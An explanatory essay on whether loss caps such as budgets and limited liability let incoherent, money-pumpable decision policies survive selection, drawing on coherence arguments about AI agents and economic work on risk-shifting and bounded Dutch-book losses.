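# Do Capped Losses Let Imprudent and Exploitable Decision Policies Survive?

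## Loss caps, prudence and selection: the terms of the question

A loss cap is any rule that limits how much an agent, or the party behind it, can lose. Company law sets one for shareholders, who can lose at most what they paid for their shares. A firm sets one when it gives a buyer, human or software, a fixed budget. Economists and decision theorists commonly expect that agents who lose by their own mistakes will either learn to choose more prudently or be replaced by agents who do. A cap reduces the loss from the worst mistakes for whoever it protects, so it might let bad ways of choosing last longer.

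A purchasing agent buys fruit for a firm. The firm is the agent's principal, the party that it acts for and that can set its budget and replace it. On the first of every month, the firm tops the agent's budget back up to 100, so the agent can lose at most 100 in any month. The agent follows a decision policy, a rule for choosing in each situation it meets. Under this policy, it prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. A policy whose preferences conflict in this way is incoherent.

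The law supplies a different kind of cap. If the firm is a company, its owners have limited liability, so they owe no more than a fixed stake, whatever debt or harm the firm leaves behind. This is a loss-shifting cap. If the firm buys on credit and cannot pay, its suppliers bear whatever the owners' stake does not cover. The owners know this, so they have less reason to watch what the firm orders. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. The purchasing agent's budget can be a loss-stopping cap instead. If the bank declines every payment beyond 100, there is no excess for anyone to bear. Moral hazard can still arise inside the budget, because the 100 belongs to the firm and the agent may not much mind spending it.

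### How three swaps produce a loss

The example of circular preferences among fruits comes from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), in which the agent loses money by making a small payment for each swap. Here each payment is 1, and the agent starts the month with a crate of apples and its full budget.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Fee | Money left |
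|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | apples | – | 100 |
| 1 | apples | quinces | 1 | 99 |
| 2 | quinces | pears | 1 | 98 |
| 3 | pears | apples | 1 | 97 |

The agent accepts each swap because it prefers the new fruit by more than the fee. After three swaps it has its original crate back and has paid 3 in fees. This is a sure loss, meaning that the trades produce it however events turn out, whatever happens to the harvest or to prices. The series of trades is a money pump because the agent finds each trade acceptable, but together they leave it with a sure loss.

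The seller can repeat the cycle. After 33 rounds the agent has 1 left, and the hundredth swap takes that and leaves it holding quinces. If the agent had been willing to pay 5 a swap, it would have lost the same 100 in 20 swaps. The budget stops the pump at 100, whereas without it the pump could run until the firm had nothing left or somebody noticed. But the pump starts again on the first of each month, so the firm can lose up to 1,200 a year.

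The fruit is a toy example, but economists also use the money pump to measure inconsistency in real purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses scanner data on shopping baskets.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an outsider can invent preferences that would excuse its behaviour. She is answering Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour at all is consistent with maximizing something. On that view, an agent that seems to have fallen for a money pump may simply like variety, just as a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has lost nothing to a money pump, because the traveller wanted the trip. A purchasing agent can also be judged more simply by what the firm wanted, which was fruit and money. The firm now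 has the same fruit and less money.

An agent with conflicting probabilities can be exploited in the same way. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a late frost at 0.6 when a seller calls it "a late frost" and at 0.5 when the seller calls it "a freeze in May", though both phrases describe the same event. Given these probabilities, the agent should be willing to buy a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the late frost comes, and to sell a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if the freeze comes. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the agent loses 0.10. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a test of probabilistic reasoning in language models, defines such a Dutch book as a set of bets that the agent prices as fair individually but that together lose it money in every possible outcome. A seller can make the loss as large as he likes by multiplying all the stakes by the same number. A loss cap prevents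 this. Under the bounded-liability condition in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026), for instance, the agent's wealth must always cover the largest payments it could owe.

### Why exploitable policies might disappear

The usual argument is that an agent that can be exploited like this should not survive for long. Levine (2026) gives a mild version in *Math for AI safety*. An agent with intransitive preferences pays to trade around a cycle and ends up poorer, so competition may eventually select for agents that behave as though they were maximizing some objective, even if nobody designed them to.

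Selection here means any process that makes worse-performing policies rarer, through failure, replacement or learning. It requires a population. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the population consists of copies of an AI agent, either the deployed instances of one model family or the successive versions of one configuration, and selection favours the behaviour that makes the population grow fastest in the long run. By that standard, a policy can lose without going broke, because an agent that pays for a few pointless swaps a month may still grow, but more slowly than a rival that pays for none.

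"Competition" is a loose word for the pressures that could displace an incoherent agent or change its habits. Grace separates three: the agent has a reason to reform itself, its makers have a reason to make it more coherent, and coherent rivals have an advantage over it. A loss cap could interfere with each in a different way.

To reform itself, an agent must first notice that its preferences conflict. In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the added classes. If the assistant prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its policy. AI Impacts list the conditions under which it would do so: the agent must be able to detect the conflict and alter its preferences, the prospect of loss must move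 it towards coherence, and the realistic loss must be large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.

A cap matters most for that last condition. If the fruit buyer has a single budget of 100 to lose, and putting its preferences in order would cost 150, the repair costs more than the buyer could lose without it. Monthly refills weaken the motive further, because the agent starts each month with a full budget while the firm bears the losses, which reach 1,200 by December.

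So the firm has the better reason to act. Grace makes the same point about her gym-buying assistant, whose makers and users have much the same incentive to stop the waste if they prefer money to nothing and can alter the program. But the cap also limits their incentive. If a better buyer costs 3,000 to install, the firm needs two and a half years of stopped leaks to recover the cost. A cap can also make a leak easier to notice. A budget that runs out on the second day of every month is hard to overlook, while a leak of the same size in a large uncapped account might go unseen for years. Caps could therefore plausibly make the firm either more or less likely to fix the problem.

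Coherence also differs somewhat from what a principal selects for. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may have perfectly consistent preferences that depend on the day of the week, but the user will still want to change the AI.

Some evidence on language models fits the idea that makers end up with more coherent agents. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured how often the choices of 20 models form an intransitive cycle and found fewer cycles in the more capable models. This finding is less certain than it sounds, because some weaker models strongly favour whichever option is in a particular position, which alone can produce cycles. When the most biased models were excluded, the correlation between capability and cycling was −0.60 on one set of comparisons (14 models) and −0.25 on another (13 models),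 the second being too weak to distinguish from chance. *AI Revealed Preferences* still treats the unfiltered results as more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That seems right for money pumps, since a seller who controls the order of the offers can exploit a bias towards the first one. The correlation doesn't show why more capable models cycle less. Their makers may have selected for it, or it may be a by-product of better training.

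*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise could also explain the remaining cycles, with each model having one consistent ranking and departing from it at random. Under the usual noise models, if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by more than such noise could explain. However, a model can break the rule without having a cycle. For example, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C only 60% breaks the rule, but its majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third.

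Competition from rivals is the harshest of Grace's routes, and its effect depends heavily on the terms of the cap. If losing 100 puts the fruit buyer out of the market for good, the cap doesn't protect the policy, which is gone after a hundred swaps. If somebody refills the budget each month, the policy returns, and its rivals' only advantage is that the firm is 100 a month poorer than it could be, which barely handicaps a sizeable firm.

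Markets do not reliably punish incoherence even without caps. Much of the literature measures incoherence against expected-utility theory, in which an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect preferences that depart from the theory, and by von Widekind on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She observes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to improve and still get the Allais paradox wrong. The paradox involves a pair of choices between gambles, to which many people give answers that expected-utility theory cannot reconcile.

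The argument is also disputed at a more basic level. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that every agent who departs from expected-utility maximization pursues dominated strategies, meaning strategies that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount his argument, an agent with incomplete preferences, one that cannot rank every pair of options, can escape exploitation by never accepting an offer it likes less than something it has already turned down. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal choice rule that protects such agents from money pumps. It opposes Wentworth and Lorell's claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. None of this helps the fruit buyer, because Petersen's rule assumes that no cycle contains a strict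 preference, and the buyer's cycle contains three.

### Bad gambles and sure losses

A prudent policy avoids sure losses and declines gambles whose full costs exceed their full gains. An agent can fail at either, and a cap on losses affects the two failures very differently.

Suppose the owners of a company have 1,000 at stake in it, and the company can enter a venture with an even chance of gaining 2,000 or losing 3,000. The venture loses 500 on average, but the owners gain 500 on average because they can lose only their 1,000. If the venture fails, creditors bear the other 2,000. Like the holder of a financial option, the owners keep the gains while their losses are capped. They can coherently take the venture, and they should if they care only about their own money and can bear the risk.

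A cap cannot make the fruit swaps profitable. If a policy's full result is *x* and the cap is *K*, the protected party ends up with the larger of *x* and −*K*. When *x* is sometimes positive, cutting off the worst outcomes raises the average and may bring it above zero. But when *x* is always negative, as it is for the swaps, the larger of *x* and −*K* is negative too. A cap of 1,000 can reduce a certain loss of 5,000 to 1,000, and it leaves the owner no reason to care whether the full loss was 5,000 or 50,000. The owner still loses 1,000, though, and would have done better to refuse the trades.

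When losses are capped, excessive gambling may therefore give a policy's holder the highest returns, and selection on those returns would then favour it. A policy vulnerable to money pumps gives its holder poor returns with or without a cap, and it can survive only where selection is too weak or too slow to remove it.

It is an open question whether caps weaken selection that far, and the answer probably depends on what happens once the money is gone. It is also unclear whether a cap set by a principal works like a legal one. Limited liability passes the harm to creditors or victims, who may have no say in how the company chooses. By contrast, the firm that tops up the fruit buyer's budget pays for every swap itself and can replace the buyer.

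## What capped losses do to an agent's choices

A woman funds her company with 20 of her own money and 80 borrowed at no interest, so it starts the year with assets of 100. The company must repay the 80 at the end of the year, and she keeps whatever is left. If the assets fall short, she receives nothing, but she has limited liability and never has to add to her 20. She therefore receives max(*A* − *D*, 0), where *A* is the value of the assets at the end of the year and *D* is the debt.

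She can put the whole 100 into one of two projects. The safe project turns it into 105. The gamble turns it into 150 or 40 with equal chance.

| Choice | Assets at year end | Owner receives | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 105 | 25 | 80 |
| Gamble, if it succeeds | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Gamble, if it fails | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 35 | 60 |

The gamble is worth 10 less than the safe project, but the owner expects 10 more from it because the lenders expect to lose 20.

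Without limited liability, she would have to cover any shortfall herself. The gamble would then bring her 70 or −40, an average of 15, so she would choose the safe project for 25. Limited liability lets her settle the debt of 80 by handing over the company, even when it is worth only 40. In effect, she holds a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price whatever it is worth. The option pays her 40 when the gamble fails and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 20 on average. Adding this to the 15 gives the 35 in the table. In general, max(*A* − *D*, 0) = (*A* − *D*) + max(*D* − *A*, 0), where the last term is the put's payoff. She pays nothing for the put because these lenders charge no interest.

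A graph of her payoff against the company's assets is flat at zero up to 80 and then rises one for one. Because this line is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, her average payoff over two outcomes is never less than her payoff from the average outcome, and is sometimes more. If the company were certain to be worth 95, she would receive 15, but the gamble gives her 35 on average even though the company's average value is also 95. She gains from such a spread only if the outcomes fall on both sides of 80. A venture that ends at 85 or 125 with equal chance gives her 25 on average, the same as the safe project. If she cares only about averages, the cap therefore makes risk attractive to her only when it is large enough for the lenders to bear part of the loss.

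### Sure losses under the same cap

If she takes up neither project and loses 5 to a money pump, the assets fall from 100 to 95. The lenders still receive their 80, and she ends the year with 15 instead of 20. She bears the whole loss, just as she would with unlimited liability.

If the assets have already fallen to 70 when the debt comes due, she will receive nothing. A further sure loss of 5 costs her nothing and leaves the lenders with 65. A loss cap can therefore give the owner a reason to take a gamble she would otherwise refuse while she still has her whole stake, but it removes her reason to avoid a sure loss only when the stake is gone.

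If the debt is not yet due, a company that has 70 and owes 80 may still recover, so a sure loss can still hurt its owner. Suppose the company has an even chance of gaining or losing 30 before the due date. Its assets will end at either 100 or 40, leaving the owner with 20 or nothing, so she expects 10. If the company first loses 5, its assets will end at 95 or 35, and she expects only 7.5. The sure loss costs her 2.5 because it reduces what she keeps if the company recovers.

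A seller who wanted to exploit the owner could do better by attaching the sure loss to a gamble. Suppose a promoter charges the company 20 to enter the gamble in the table. The assets now end at 130 or 20, so the owner receives 50 or nothing, an average of 25. That equals what the safe project gives her, so she would agree to any fee below 20, even though a fee of 20 lowers the company's average value to 75. She pays the fee only if the gamble succeeds, since the lenders pay it if the gamble fails. Taking the same 20 from the company without the gamble would have cost her her entire stake.

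She may also welcome a loss to the company if some of the money comes back to her. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz mention Akerlof and Romer's argument that bank managers may "loot" a bank through practices such as insider lending, even if this makes it insolvent. When the company has 70 and no prospect of recovery, a deal that costs it 5 and privately pays the owner 1 leaves her better off. Her preferences may be coherent even though the company looks to an outsider as if it is falling for a money pump.

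### Lenders who expect the gamble

The owner chooses the riskier project because she keeps its gains while someone else bears part of its losses, which economists call risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976) used it to explain why large companies are not financed by one owner's tiny stake and a great deal of debt. They observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested $10,000, because she would have a strong incentive to pursue projects with very high payoffs and very little chance of success. They compare her to someone playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed rate of interest, who can lose only a small stake of her own.

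Their model starts with two projects that have the same cost and market value, but one is riskier. They treat the shareholders as holding a call option, a right to buy the firm back from the lenders by repaying the debt. (Owning the firm subject to its debt and holding a put gives the same payoff.) A call is worth more when the underlying asset is riskier, so the owner gains by promising lenders the safer project, selling them the debt and then switching to the riskier one.

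She may gain even if switching makes the whole firm less valuable. Write *V* for the value of the firm, *B* for the lenders' claim and *S* for the owner's, with 1 for the safer project and 2 for the riskier. Then

*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂).

In the company with 20 of its owner's money, the lenders lose 20 from the switch. The owner gains 10 of that, and the other 10 is destroyed.

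Jensen and Meckling add that lenders who foresee this will assume she will choose the riskier project and set their terms accordingly. To expect their 80 back, the lenders in the example must demand a promise of 120, since half of 120 plus half of 40 is 80. The owner would then get nothing from the safe project, because all 105 would go to the lenders. She gambles and expects 15, which is less than the 20 she put in. If she could have committed to the safe project, she could have borrowed at no interest and ended with 25. She now bears the gamble's entire expected loss of 10, and would do better not to borrow at all.

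So she has a reason to pay to restrict her own choices. She could accept covenants in the loan agreement that limit dividends or further borrowing, or hire an outside auditor to check her accounts. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such terms can protect lenders completely, because the agreement would have to cover most of the firm's operations and the lenders would end up managing it. Noe and Smith, in *The Buck Stops Where?*, give an example of a choice that covenants are unlikely to prevent. A firm can save money by hiring mediocre risk managers, who handle routine problems well enough but fail in a crisis. This raises profits in most years and exposes the creditors to a huge loss in a bad one, but a court could hardly judge whether the firm had hired the wrong people.

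Charging a borrower more interest to cover the lender's risk can also make her choices worse. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that if a borrower is indifferent between two projects, a higher interest rate makes her prefer the one more likely to end in bankruptcy. She pays the higher rate only when she can repay, so it reduces her expected profit more on the project that is more likely to succeed.

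Suppose she borrows the full 100 for a project and puts up no collateral. One project pays 150 with a chance of 0.9, and a riskier one pays 180 with a chance of 0.5. Either pays nothing if it fails. At 12% interest she expects 0.9 × 38 = 34.2 from the first project and 0.5 × 68 = 34 from the second, so she chooses the first. At 13% she expects 33.3 from the first and 33.5 from the second, so she switches. The lender's expected repayment falls from 100.8 to 56.5. No higher rate can make up the difference, because the riskier project can never pay the lender more than 90 on average.

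Interest rates also affect who applies for loans. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, applicants know how risky their projects are and the bank does not. For projects with the same average return, the riskier ones are worth more to a borrower with limited liability, so the safest applicants drop out first as the rate rises. In Noe and Smith's example, one borrower has a project certain to return 10%, and another has a project that returns 20% or nothing with equal chance. At an interest rate of 5%, both apply. At 11%, the first cannot make a profit, but the second still applies because she can gain 9% and has nothing of her own to lose.

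A bank may therefore prefer to keep its interest rate moderate and turn some applicants away, even when they offer to pay more. Demanding collateral does not always solve the problem. In one version of the model, it leads any given borrower to choose safer projects, but it also attracts richer borrowers, who mind risk less and choose riskier ones.

How often owners actually shift risk is a separate matter. Fama and Miller published their own numerical example of the conflict but thought it probably unimportant in practice, because investments that are worth more than they cost usually make shares more valuable and debts safer. Jensen and Meckling reply that the importance of the conflict is an empirical question, and bank records and laboratory experiments have since addressed it. Some of the gambles that a cap encourages can also be useful, since Noe and Smith point out that firms may invest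 too little in innovation when others can copy the results, and a push towards risk can offset that.

### Harm to people who never agreed to lend

A lender can refuse the owner's terms or charge for them, but a passer-by hit by her delivery van cannot. If the owner has too few assets to pay for the harm she may cause, lawyers call her judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. He may therefore take too little care. He may also take up activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

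In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care. An accident does harm ℓ and has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as he spends more. The efficient level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the law makes him pay for any accident he causes, a risk-neutral injurer with assets *y* smaller than ℓ minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The poorer he is, the less care he takes, and below some level of assets he takes none.

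Suppose a workshop has a 10% chance each year of a fire that does $100,000 of damage to its neighbours. The owner can cut the chance to 5% with extra effort, which he would pay up to $2,000 to avoid. The effort prevents $5,000 of expected damage, so it is worth making. But if he has only $30,000 to lose, it saves him 5% of that, or $1,500, so he does not bother. He would need more than $40,000 in assets for the effort to be worthwhile to him.

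The result depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability he pays for the fire however careful he was, but under a negligence rule he pays only if he was careless. Taking proper care then removes a 10% chance of losing $30,000, which is worth $3,000 to him, so he takes it. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, injurers start to take efficient care at a level of assets below the harm they might cause, where they would still take less care under strict liability.

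*On the Judgment Proof Problem* agrees with Shavell that negligence produces more care when care takes effort, but finds that strict liability produces more when care costs money. This reversal does not occur in every case. If the workshop's owner had to spend $2,000 in cash on care, he would do so under strict liability once he had more than $38,000, and under negligence once he had more than $20,000. Strict liability would be slightly more effective than before, because some of the cash would otherwise have gone to his neighbours, but negligence would still lead poorer injurers to take care.

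Shavell explains why even a cautious injurer often won't buy the insurance that would restore the incentive the cap removed. If the man with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he would never have borne. Below some level of assets he buys no insurance, even if he dislikes risk. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules may improve decisions about how much care to take and which activities to take up. But they can also shut out people with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

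Unlike the owner who gambled with borrowed money to make a large gain, the workshop's owner may only be saving himself some trouble. The cap on his losses affects his choices even if he never takes a risk to get rich.

### Risk aversion and betting for resurrection

So far the owner has cared only about her average payoff. Most people also dislike risk, and that can outweigh the incentive to gamble that the put option creates. Suppose she has no other wealth and values her final wealth at its square root, so each extra unit means less to her than the one before. The safe project is then worth √25 = 5 to her, and the gamble is worth half of √70, or about 4.2. She chooses the safe project, even though she has limited liability and the gamble pays more on average.

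She becomes less cautious as her stake shrinks. If her stake is *s* and the projects change the company's assets by the same amounts as before, the safe project adds 5 and the gamble adds 50 or takes away 60. She chooses the gamble when half of √(*s* + 50) exceeds √(*s* + 5), which happens when *s* is below 10. She therefore chooses the safe project with a stake of 20, but gambles if a few bad months reduce it to 5. She gambles then because she has less to lose and success would bring her nearly as much as before, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

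Economists call this betting for resurrection. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997) studied it for owners who dislike risk in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*. They found that such an owner takes more risk under limited liability than under full liability, and that below some level of wealth she takes as much risk as she can. Her portfolio may also be inefficient, meaning that another would offer a higher average return for no more risk. A fully liable investor who disliked risk would have no reason to hold it.

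Noe and Smith report that creditors sued the owners of Tri-State Paving, a small Californian contractor, after they drove to Las Vegas to gamble with the company's liquid assets. The owners faced imminent bankruptcy, so they could keep the firm if they won enough and would be no worse off than they already expected to be if they lost.

The threshold also shows why a convex payoff does not by itself determine how much risk someone will take. Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, showed that no pay scheme makes everyone who maximizes expected utility more willing to take risks. An option's expected payoff rises as outcomes become more spread out, but the option also changes how much money its holder has in each outcome, and so how much she values the next unit. With a stake of 20, the owner in the example has enough to lose that the second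 effect outweighs the first.

The threshold makes no such difference when a loss is certain. An owner with a stake of 5 will gamble, but she still wants to avoid losing the 5 to a money pump, which would leave her with nothing. She may even dislike such a loss more when she is poor. Under the square-root rule, losing her last 5 matters more to her than falling from 20 to 15.

### Future profits as a restraint

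All of these examples end after one decision. A company that survives can earn profits next year, and an owner whose gamble bankrupts it loses those profits too. Suppose the right to stay in business is worth *F* to her on top of this year's payoff. If she again cares only about averages, the safe project is worth 25 + *F* to her and the gamble is worth 35 + *F*/2, so she chooses the safe project when *F* is at least 20. For example, *F* is 20 if she can leave her stake of 20 in the company and draw 5 a year from it forever. At a discount rate of 12.5%, that income is worth 40, which is 20 more than the stake she could have taken out.

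Hellmann and colleagues build this into a model of banks with insured depositors. Each year a bank can buy a prudent asset, or a gambling asset that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank, which forfeits what they call its franchise value, meaning the discounted value of its future profits. The bank stays prudent when

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV_P.

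The left side is the extra profit the bank expects from gambling for one year. The right side is the chance that the gamble fails, 1 − θ, multiplied by the franchise value, where *V*_P is the value of a prudent bank and δ discounts it by a year. The company's owner faced the same comparison, with an extra 10 on the left and half of *F* on the right.

Competition can make gambling more attractive. If rivals halve the owner's profit to 2.5 a year, her future income is worth only 20, no more than the stake, and she gambles. In the banks' version, competition raises the interest they pay depositors until future profits are too small to deter them from gambling. Hellmann and colleagues show that in a sufficiently competitive market without further regulation, every bank gambles. They also cite Keeley (1990), who linked reforms that increased competition among American banks to lower franchise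 values and more bank failures in the 1980s.

Requiring banks to put in more of their own money gives them more to lose, but that capital is costly, so the requirement also lowers their future profits. In the model, the second effect outweighs the first when banks care enough about the future, and a higher capital requirement then makes them more inclined to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues would combine capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects the banks' profits. Their result also depends on the regulator closing each bank as soon as it becomes insolvent. A bank that stays open after losing its capital has little future profit to protect and may gamble in the hope of recovering.

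Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks*, found a similar restraint among hedge-fund managers, who often receive a share of profits only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Over a fixed period, this pay arrangement is an option that rewards risk-taking. But when the contract has no set end, even a manager who is indifferent to risk limits the fund's exposure, because a large loss today makes future fees harder to earn. A principal who threatens to shrink an agent's budget after a loss applies the same kind of pressure.

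Future borrowing can restrain an owner even if she expects no profits. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, consider an owner with 10 of her own money and 70 of debt. A safe project keeps the firm's value at 80, a risky one moves it to 100 or 60 with equal chance, and bankruptcy costs 10. Lenders expect her to choose the risky project, so they demand a promised repayment of 90 for their 70. She chooses it and expects to end with 5, down from 10 because of the expected cost of bankruptcy.

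Now she makes the choice twice, starting with 30 of her own and the same debt of 70. If she plays safe in the first year, she can borrow safely again in the second and expects to keep her 30. If she takes the risk and wins, she has 50. If she loses, the firm is worth 80 with debt of 70, the earlier position from which she could expect only 5. The average of 50 and 5 is 27.5, so she plays safe. She would do so even if the risky project raised the firm's average value by 2, because she would still expect only 29.5 after paying for her own recklessness following a loss.

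This works only for a firm with a moderate amount of debt. An owner with plenty of her own money can borrow safely whatever happens, so she has nothing to protect by avoiding risk. An owner already deep in debt can no longer borrow safely, so she gambles as she would if there were only one year. Berg and Heider's result also depends on the debt being short-term and on the owner being unable to sell assets cheaply to repay it. If the debt lasts both years, her lenders charge at the start for the expected bankruptcy, and she is no longer cautious in the first year.

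## How much an incoherent agent can lose under a cap

The fruit buyer lost money because its preferences were circular. An agent can also lose money because its forecast today conflicts with the forecast it expects to hold tomorrow.

Suppose an agent has 110 and will buy or sell any bet at the fair price under its current forecast. Today it puts the chance of a late frost at 0.6. Tomorrow it will read a weather bulletin, which it thinks is equally likely to be cold or mild. After a cold bulletin it will put the chance at 0.8, and after a mild one at 0.2. These average 0.5, so its forecast today is 0.1 higher than the one it expects to hold tomorrow.

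*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* describes three trades that exploit such a conflict, following earlier constructions by the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. Today, a bookmaker sells the agent 100 frost tickets for 60, each of which pays 1 if the frost comes. He also gives the agent 50 for a promise to pay him, tomorrow, whatever it then thinks 100 frost tickets are worth. The agent accepts 50 because it expects to pay 80 or 20 with equal chance. Tomorrow, after the bulletin, he buys 100 frost tickets from the agent at its new price.

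| When | What the agent does | Money after a cold bulletin | Money after a mild bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 110 | 110 |
| Today | Buys 100 frost tickets for 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Today | Sells the promise for 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Tomorrow | Keeps the promise by paying 80 or 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Tomorrow | Sells 100 frost tickets for 80 or 20 | 100 | 100 |

If the frost comes, the agent receives 100 on the tickets it bought and pays 100 on the tickets it sold. If it doesn't, the agent receives and pays nothing. It therefore ends with 100 either way, a sure loss of 10. If its present forecast had been too low instead of too high, the bookmaker could have made the same trades with tickets that pay when there is no frost.

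The agent is not protected from a money pump just because today's forecast of 0.6 lies between the two forecasts it might hold tomorrow. Hellman and Pintér (2024) prove in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* that an agent escapes this kind of money pump only if its present forecast is an average of its possible later ones, weighted by the probabilities it now gives to the evidence that would lead to each.

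### The largest sure loss

The bookmaker's profit grows with the stakes, so he would like to sell more than 100 tickets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* sets no limit on stakes, so it records whether a Dutch book exists against a language model but not the size of the guaranteed loss.

The bounded-liability condition in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* limits how many tickets the bookmaker can trade. It requires the agent to have enough money to cover every contract it has sold, without counting the contracts it holds. After tomorrow's trades, the agent will have 100 in money and could owe 100 on the tickets it sold, so the bookmaker will have traded as many tickets as the condition allows.

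The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the agent starts with wealth of 1, the bookmaker trades α tickets, and the two forecasts differ by *D*. The agent loses α*D*, so it has 1 − α*D* left to cover a possible payment of α. The condition requires

1 − α*D* ≥ α, or α ≤ 1/(1 + *D*).

At the largest stake allowed, the agent loses

α*D* = *D*/(1 + *D*).

In the example, *D* is 0.1 and the agent loses 0.1/1.1 of its wealth, or 9.1%. If *D* were 0.5, it would lose 33.3%.

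When there are more than two possible outcomes, *D* is the total variation distance between the forecasts, which is the largest difference between the forecasts' probabilities for any one event. It is also the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to turn one forecast into the other. An event can combine several outcomes, so two forecasts that differ by only a few percentage points on each of ten possible temperatures may differ by much more on whether the blossom will freeze. The bookmaker does best by betting on the event where the forecasts differ most.

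*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* also proves that no other set of trades at the agent's prices can take more. Let *L* be the sure loss. The bookmaker can profit only from the difference between the values that the agent's present and expected forecasts put on the contracts traded today. That difference is at most *D* times the gap between the best and worst payoffs on those contracts. The agent ends with at most 1 − *L*, and because it must cover every contract it sells, the gap cannot exceed that amount. Therefore *L* ≤ *D*(1 − *L*), which rearranges to *L* ≤ *D*/(1 + *D*).

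The rule about cover limits the agent's loss in one round to half its wealth, even when its two forecasts have no outcome in common, so that *D* is 1. Suppose the broker instead let the agent count the tickets it holds, valued at the agent's own prices, against its debts. The bookmaker could then trade 1,100 tickets instead of 100. The agent would pay 660 and receive 550 for the promise, and tomorrow's payments would cancel as before. It would never owe more than it could pay, but it would lose all 110 in one round. A cap on total losses therefore protects an incoherent agent much less than a rule that makes it set money aside for each contract.

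Other ways of limiting the bets give different measures of the same incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the amount the bettors put in escrow. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) instead limits the total stake, which is the sum of the sizes of all the bets, and measures the profit an exploiter can guarantee per unit staked. The agent that priced "a late frost" at 0.6 and "a freeze in May" at 0.5 loses 0.10 on two bets of 1 each, or 5% of the total stake. Under the bounded-liability condition, the same pair of bets can take 9.1% of its wealth. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved that if each bet has its own limit, the largest sure loss equals a weighted distance between the agent's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones.

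### The same book ten times over

After one round at *D* = 0.1, the agent keeps 1/1.1 of its wealth. If nobody refills its stake, it has 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, of its starting wealth after ten rounds, so an agent that started with 100 has lost 61.4. If somebody restores the stake to 100 after every round, the agent loses 90.9 over the ten rounds and is still trading with a full stake.

| *D* | Lost in one round | Left of 100 after ten rounds without refill | Total lost in ten rounds with refill |
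|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 90.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 333.3 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 500.0 |

Without refill, the agent never quite runs out of money, because it loses only a share of what is left each round. The bookmaker's takings therefore shrink, from 9.1 in the first round to 3.9 in the tenth, whereas with refill they stay at 9.1.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the incoherence recurs unchanged. Each round needs a new event on which the agent's forecasts conflict by the same amount, and the agent must not learn from its losses. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* defines coherence locally, so it can hold for one forecast and one kind of evidence and fail for another. An agent that contradicts itself about frost after reading a bulletin may be consistent about rain. The bookmaker would then have to wait for another frost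 or look for a different conflict.

### What an exploiter can earn

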